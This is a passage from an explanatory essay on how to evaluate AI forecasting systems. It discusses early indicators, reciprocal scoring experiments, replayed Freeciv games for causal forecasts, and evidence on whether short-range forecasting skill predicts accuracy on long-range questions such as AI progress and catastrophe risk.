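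Forecasts can also cause the events they predict. If a widely read site gives a bank a 60% chance of failing and customers withdraw their money, the bank may fail because of the forecast, which would then score 0.16.

Some forecasters account for how people will respond to a risk when they estimate it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, forecasters disagreed about how likely an AI-related catastrophe was to kill 10% of the world's population, and some expected warning events to lead to protective rules before the toll got that high. If a government took their low estimates as a reason not to prepare such rules, it would remove part of the basis for those estimates.

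### Early indicators and narrow questions

A user who cannot wait until 2040 can ask about something that happens sooner and bears on the answer. Astral Codex Ten reports a 7% forecast that the rate of colds in the United States will halve by 2040. An early indicator might be whether a product against respiratory infections passes a large clinical trial by the end of 2029. Suppose the system gives that a 25% chance, and puts the chance of halving at 20% if it happens. To be consistent with 7% overall, it must then give about 2.7% if it does not:

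0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 2.7% ≈ 7%

In 2030 a resolver can score the 25%, and the user can move to 20% or 2.7% depending on the trial's result. Nobody can score either of those two numbers until 2040. A system that gave 8% and 6.7% instead would also be consistent with 7%, but its forecasts would imply that the trial barely matters. The score on the indicator cannot show which system better estimated the link between the trial and the final outcome.

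The Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard, begun in September, uses this approach for long-range risks. It takes the median forecast of four leading models, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The models gave a 0.47% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. They also forecast the best score any AI model will have six months later on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability. Their median for 10 March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a result at the top quarter of its own range, its risk forecast for 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.42, which would raise 0.47% to about 0.67%.

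Anyone will be able to score the 176 in March 2027. If the index comes out high, readers can also check whether the models raise their risk forecasts by roughly as much as they said they would. That would test whether the models follow their own reasoning, but not whether 0.67% was right, and other news and changes of model would make the result harder to interpret.

A set of narrow questions, like those Metaculus suggests in place of "Will the US decline as a world power?", covers a broad question better than one indicator can, but it may still miss the part that matters. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that AI systems reached 94% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, in September 2026, years earlier than Todd had forecast. But as he and most forecasters had expected, large effects on economic output and employment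 had not appeared. Someone who had asked only about test scores would have drawn the wrong conclusion about AI's effect on the economy, even if every answer was correct.

The questions that resolve first are a skewed sample of the full set. In early 2026, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* made this point about that benchmark, where the resolved questions were mostly short-term and rich in data, while the longer-term ones that rely on judgement were still open. A user should therefore choose the questions and set their weights before any of them resolves.

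### Predicting another group's answer

Reciprocal scoring doesn't require an outcome. The organiser divides skilled forecasters into separate groups and scores each person on how close they come to another group's median forecast. Forecasters who expect the other group to work hard and get near the truth do best by working out the truth themselves.

Karger and colleagues illustrate the weak point with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if all three give the same number. A guess of zero takes no effort, a quick search suggests 100 million, and serious modelling gives 500 million. The three could settle on any of these numbers, and none of them would gain by changing alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, and everyone believes that careful work leads to the same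 answer, only 500 million can win.

The method depends on forecasters expecting the others to be unbiased. In a simplified version of the researchers' model, a forecaster gives weight α to being right and weight π to matching the others. The best report is then:

(α × own estimate of the truth + π × expected forecast of the others) / (α + π)

If the forecaster expects the others to be right, both terms reward the same number and the report is honest. If the forecaster thinks the others are 100,000 deaths too low, and cares three times as much about matching them as about being accurate, the report will be 75,000 deaths below the forecaster's own estimate.

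One proposal is to use large teams that share information, so that a fact known to someone on one team is probably known to the other team too. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The organiser can hide who is on which team to stop friends on opposite teams from agreeing on answers.

The first of two studies tested the method on ten questions that did resolve, about subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. In June 2021, 1,284 online participants forecast values for the end of that month. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups, which differed in how people could win a $100 bonus:

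| Group | Who won the bonus | People | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | The five closest to the outcomes | 423 | −0.53 |
| Reciprocal | The five closest to a panel of superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 |
| Control | Five people drawn at random | 433 | −0.34 |

Error is measured in standard deviations from the control group's average, and lower is better. The reciprocal group did as well as the Brier group (p = 0.40) and clearly better than the control group. Seventeen superforecasters competing on Brier scores reached −0.87. When the researchers scored each person's full range rather than only the middle value, the reciprocal group was slightly worse than the Brier group (−0.51 against −0.61, p = 0.03).

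This is good evidence that the method gets people to try, at least on forecasts a few weeks ahead. But the participants were predicting the forecasts of a panel that had been rewarded for matching the outcomes, and a panel on an unanswerable question can't be rewarded that way.

For the second study, in August 2020, two teams of about a dozen people with strong records forecast American COVID-19 deaths. They estimated the total with no new policy, then the total under each of eleven policies and two combinations. The teams had no contact, yet their rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Together they expected the combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, more than 40,000. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 respondents said they had always reported their exact beliefs.

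But agreement does not guarantee accuracy. The forecasters' median for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the total was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, and the country had passed 316,000 by late September. The ranking of policies could still be right despite these baseline errors, but people who expect too few deaths will probably also underestimate how many a policy can prevent. Later research supported some of the ranking, such as the weak effect of banning gatherings of more than 50 people. It gave much less support to stay-at-home orders, which the teams had ranked as the best single policy, though the orders that states issued were often looser than the one in the question.

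Reciprocal scoring is probably less reliable between AI systems than between people. Two groups of agents that run the same model can agree almost perfectly and still be wrong, just as Kota's resolvers often made the same mistakes. It would be better to compare forecasts from different developers' models at a minimum, and preferably to compare the models' forecasts with people's.

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) judged language models' risk estimates partly by their closeness to those of human expert panels. In one comparison, the models were closer to one panel than two human panels were to each other. This shows that a model can stand in for a panel in minutes instead of months, but the panel may still be wrong. On the risk dashboard, the models estimated a 6% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, while a panel of experts estimated 2% on a similar question. Scoring by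 closeness would penalize the models for this difference, although nobody yet knows which figure is better.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), which Tetlock co-wrote, recommends reciprocal scoring as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores. It also applies the method to other judgements, such as which short-term questions are most informative about a long-range risk. That would help in choosing early indicators, though the scores would still measure agreement between forecasters.

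### Replaying a game of Freeciv

Causal forecasts would be easy to score if someone could run history again with one change. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is doing this with *Freeciv*, a free clone of the empire-building strategy game *Civilization*. The researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on from there as many times as they like.

Suppose an AI system forecasts how a peace treaty on turn 100 of a game would change an empire's chance of losing its capital. Researchers replay the game 200 times with the treaty and 200 times without it. If the capital falls in 60 of the games with the treaty and 100 of those without, the treaty lowers the risk by about 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 11 to 29. The researchers can then compare the system's forecast with this measured effect instead of a single outcome.

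Researchers can also use the same game to test whether a system confuses conditional and causal questions. If losing players are more likely to seek peace, the capital may fall more often in games where a player chose to sign a treaty. A system that distinguishes the two questions should forecast a higher risk when it learns that a player chose to sign, and a lower risk when the researchers impose the treaty. The researchers could also test for self-altering forecasts by showing the forecast to the players in half of the replays.

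The weakness of this approach is that results from the game may not carry over to the real world. Alexander concedes that the real world is harder to forecast, but sees no obvious reason why the gaps between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts should be different there. They might differ because a game has fixed rules, which a model may have learned in training, whereas many policy questions are hard because nobody knows the rules. A system that fails in *Freeciv* is unlikely to do well on tax policy, but success in the game would be much weaker evidence that it can. Alexander gives no results from the project.

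### Does skill on short questions carry over to long ones?

A system that does well on questions about next month may not be reliable on questions about 2050. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere, 2023) gives two reasons for doubt. Forecasters cannot practise on long questions, because each one takes years to resolve. They may also learn habits from short questions that fail on long ones, such as assuming that things change more slowly than people think. Metaculus gives its bots a similar rule by telling them to put extra weight on the status quo.

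Past forecasts are of little help in testing this. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that most past forecasts over ten years or more cannot be compared with a simple baseline, so it is hard to tell whether they were difficult. The forecasters' incentives to be accurate were also usually weak or unclear.

The best direct evidence comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions, some of them about the risk of human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 to resolve. The correlations between accuracy on those questions and views on long-range risks were all close to zero. A reader who picked out the most accurate people would therefore still not have known whether to believe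 the high risk estimates or the low ones. Short-range skill could still be useful at long range, since nobody knows yet who was right about the risks.

Forecasters in the tournament underestimated AI progress. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance, and experts a 24.6% chance, to the results that AI systems achieved on four tests. The largest surprise was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

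Later forecasts over much shorter periods also underestimated AI progress. In August 2025 Todd expected AI systems to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a higher forecast than most, but they had reached 40% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it was $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054, but OpenAI published its computer-checked proof on the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. Since many of these forecasts looked only a year or two ahead, their errors seem to come more from the difficulty of predicting AI progress than from how far ahead they looked.

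According to Alexander, some experts don't think these misses reveal a problem. Good methods sometimes give wrong answers, as Todd's account shows. In early 2025 he could not tell whether AI would continue on the previous year's faster trend or return to the slower one, so his forecasts were often halfway between the two. If a test score is equally likely to end up at 20% or 60%, a forecast of 40% has the smallest expected squared error, but it will miss by 20 points either way. The misses also share a cause. Ten forecasts about AI progress whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent ones.

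This defence works for one surprise but is weaker for a series. Alexander writes that top forecasters have underestimated AI every year. Forecasters can see last year's results before they make this year's forecasts, so a sound method should guess too low only about half the time, and the chance of it doing so four years in a row would be 1 in 16. Todd also admits to a real mistake. He treated a rise in a test score from 10% to 20% as much larger than one from 2% to 4%, although the two are equal steps on the curves that such scores tend to follow. He says that his forecasts improved after he corrected this.

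Forecasters do not always underestimate progress. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed predictions that 352 AI scientists had made about 32 milestones some six years earlier, and judged them "just right" overall. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. So a user cannot correct long-range forecasts by assuming that everything will happen sooner than the system says. A better safeguard is to compare each forecast with a simple extension of the current trend, which the tournament's individual forecasters failed to beat on the resolved questions.

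People who were right about AI may also be less reliable on other subjects. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier scenario that correctly predicted chatbots, AI agents and the size of the largest training runs. Its forecasts about politics and culture mostly failed. Nardo attributes this kind of success in forecasting AI largely to extending straight lines on logarithmic graphs, a method that often cannot be applied to political change. An AI system with an excellent record on economic data could likewise be less reliable on questions about a war.

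The next large test of longer forecasts comes in 2030, when another group of the tournament's questions resolves. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and experts 9%.
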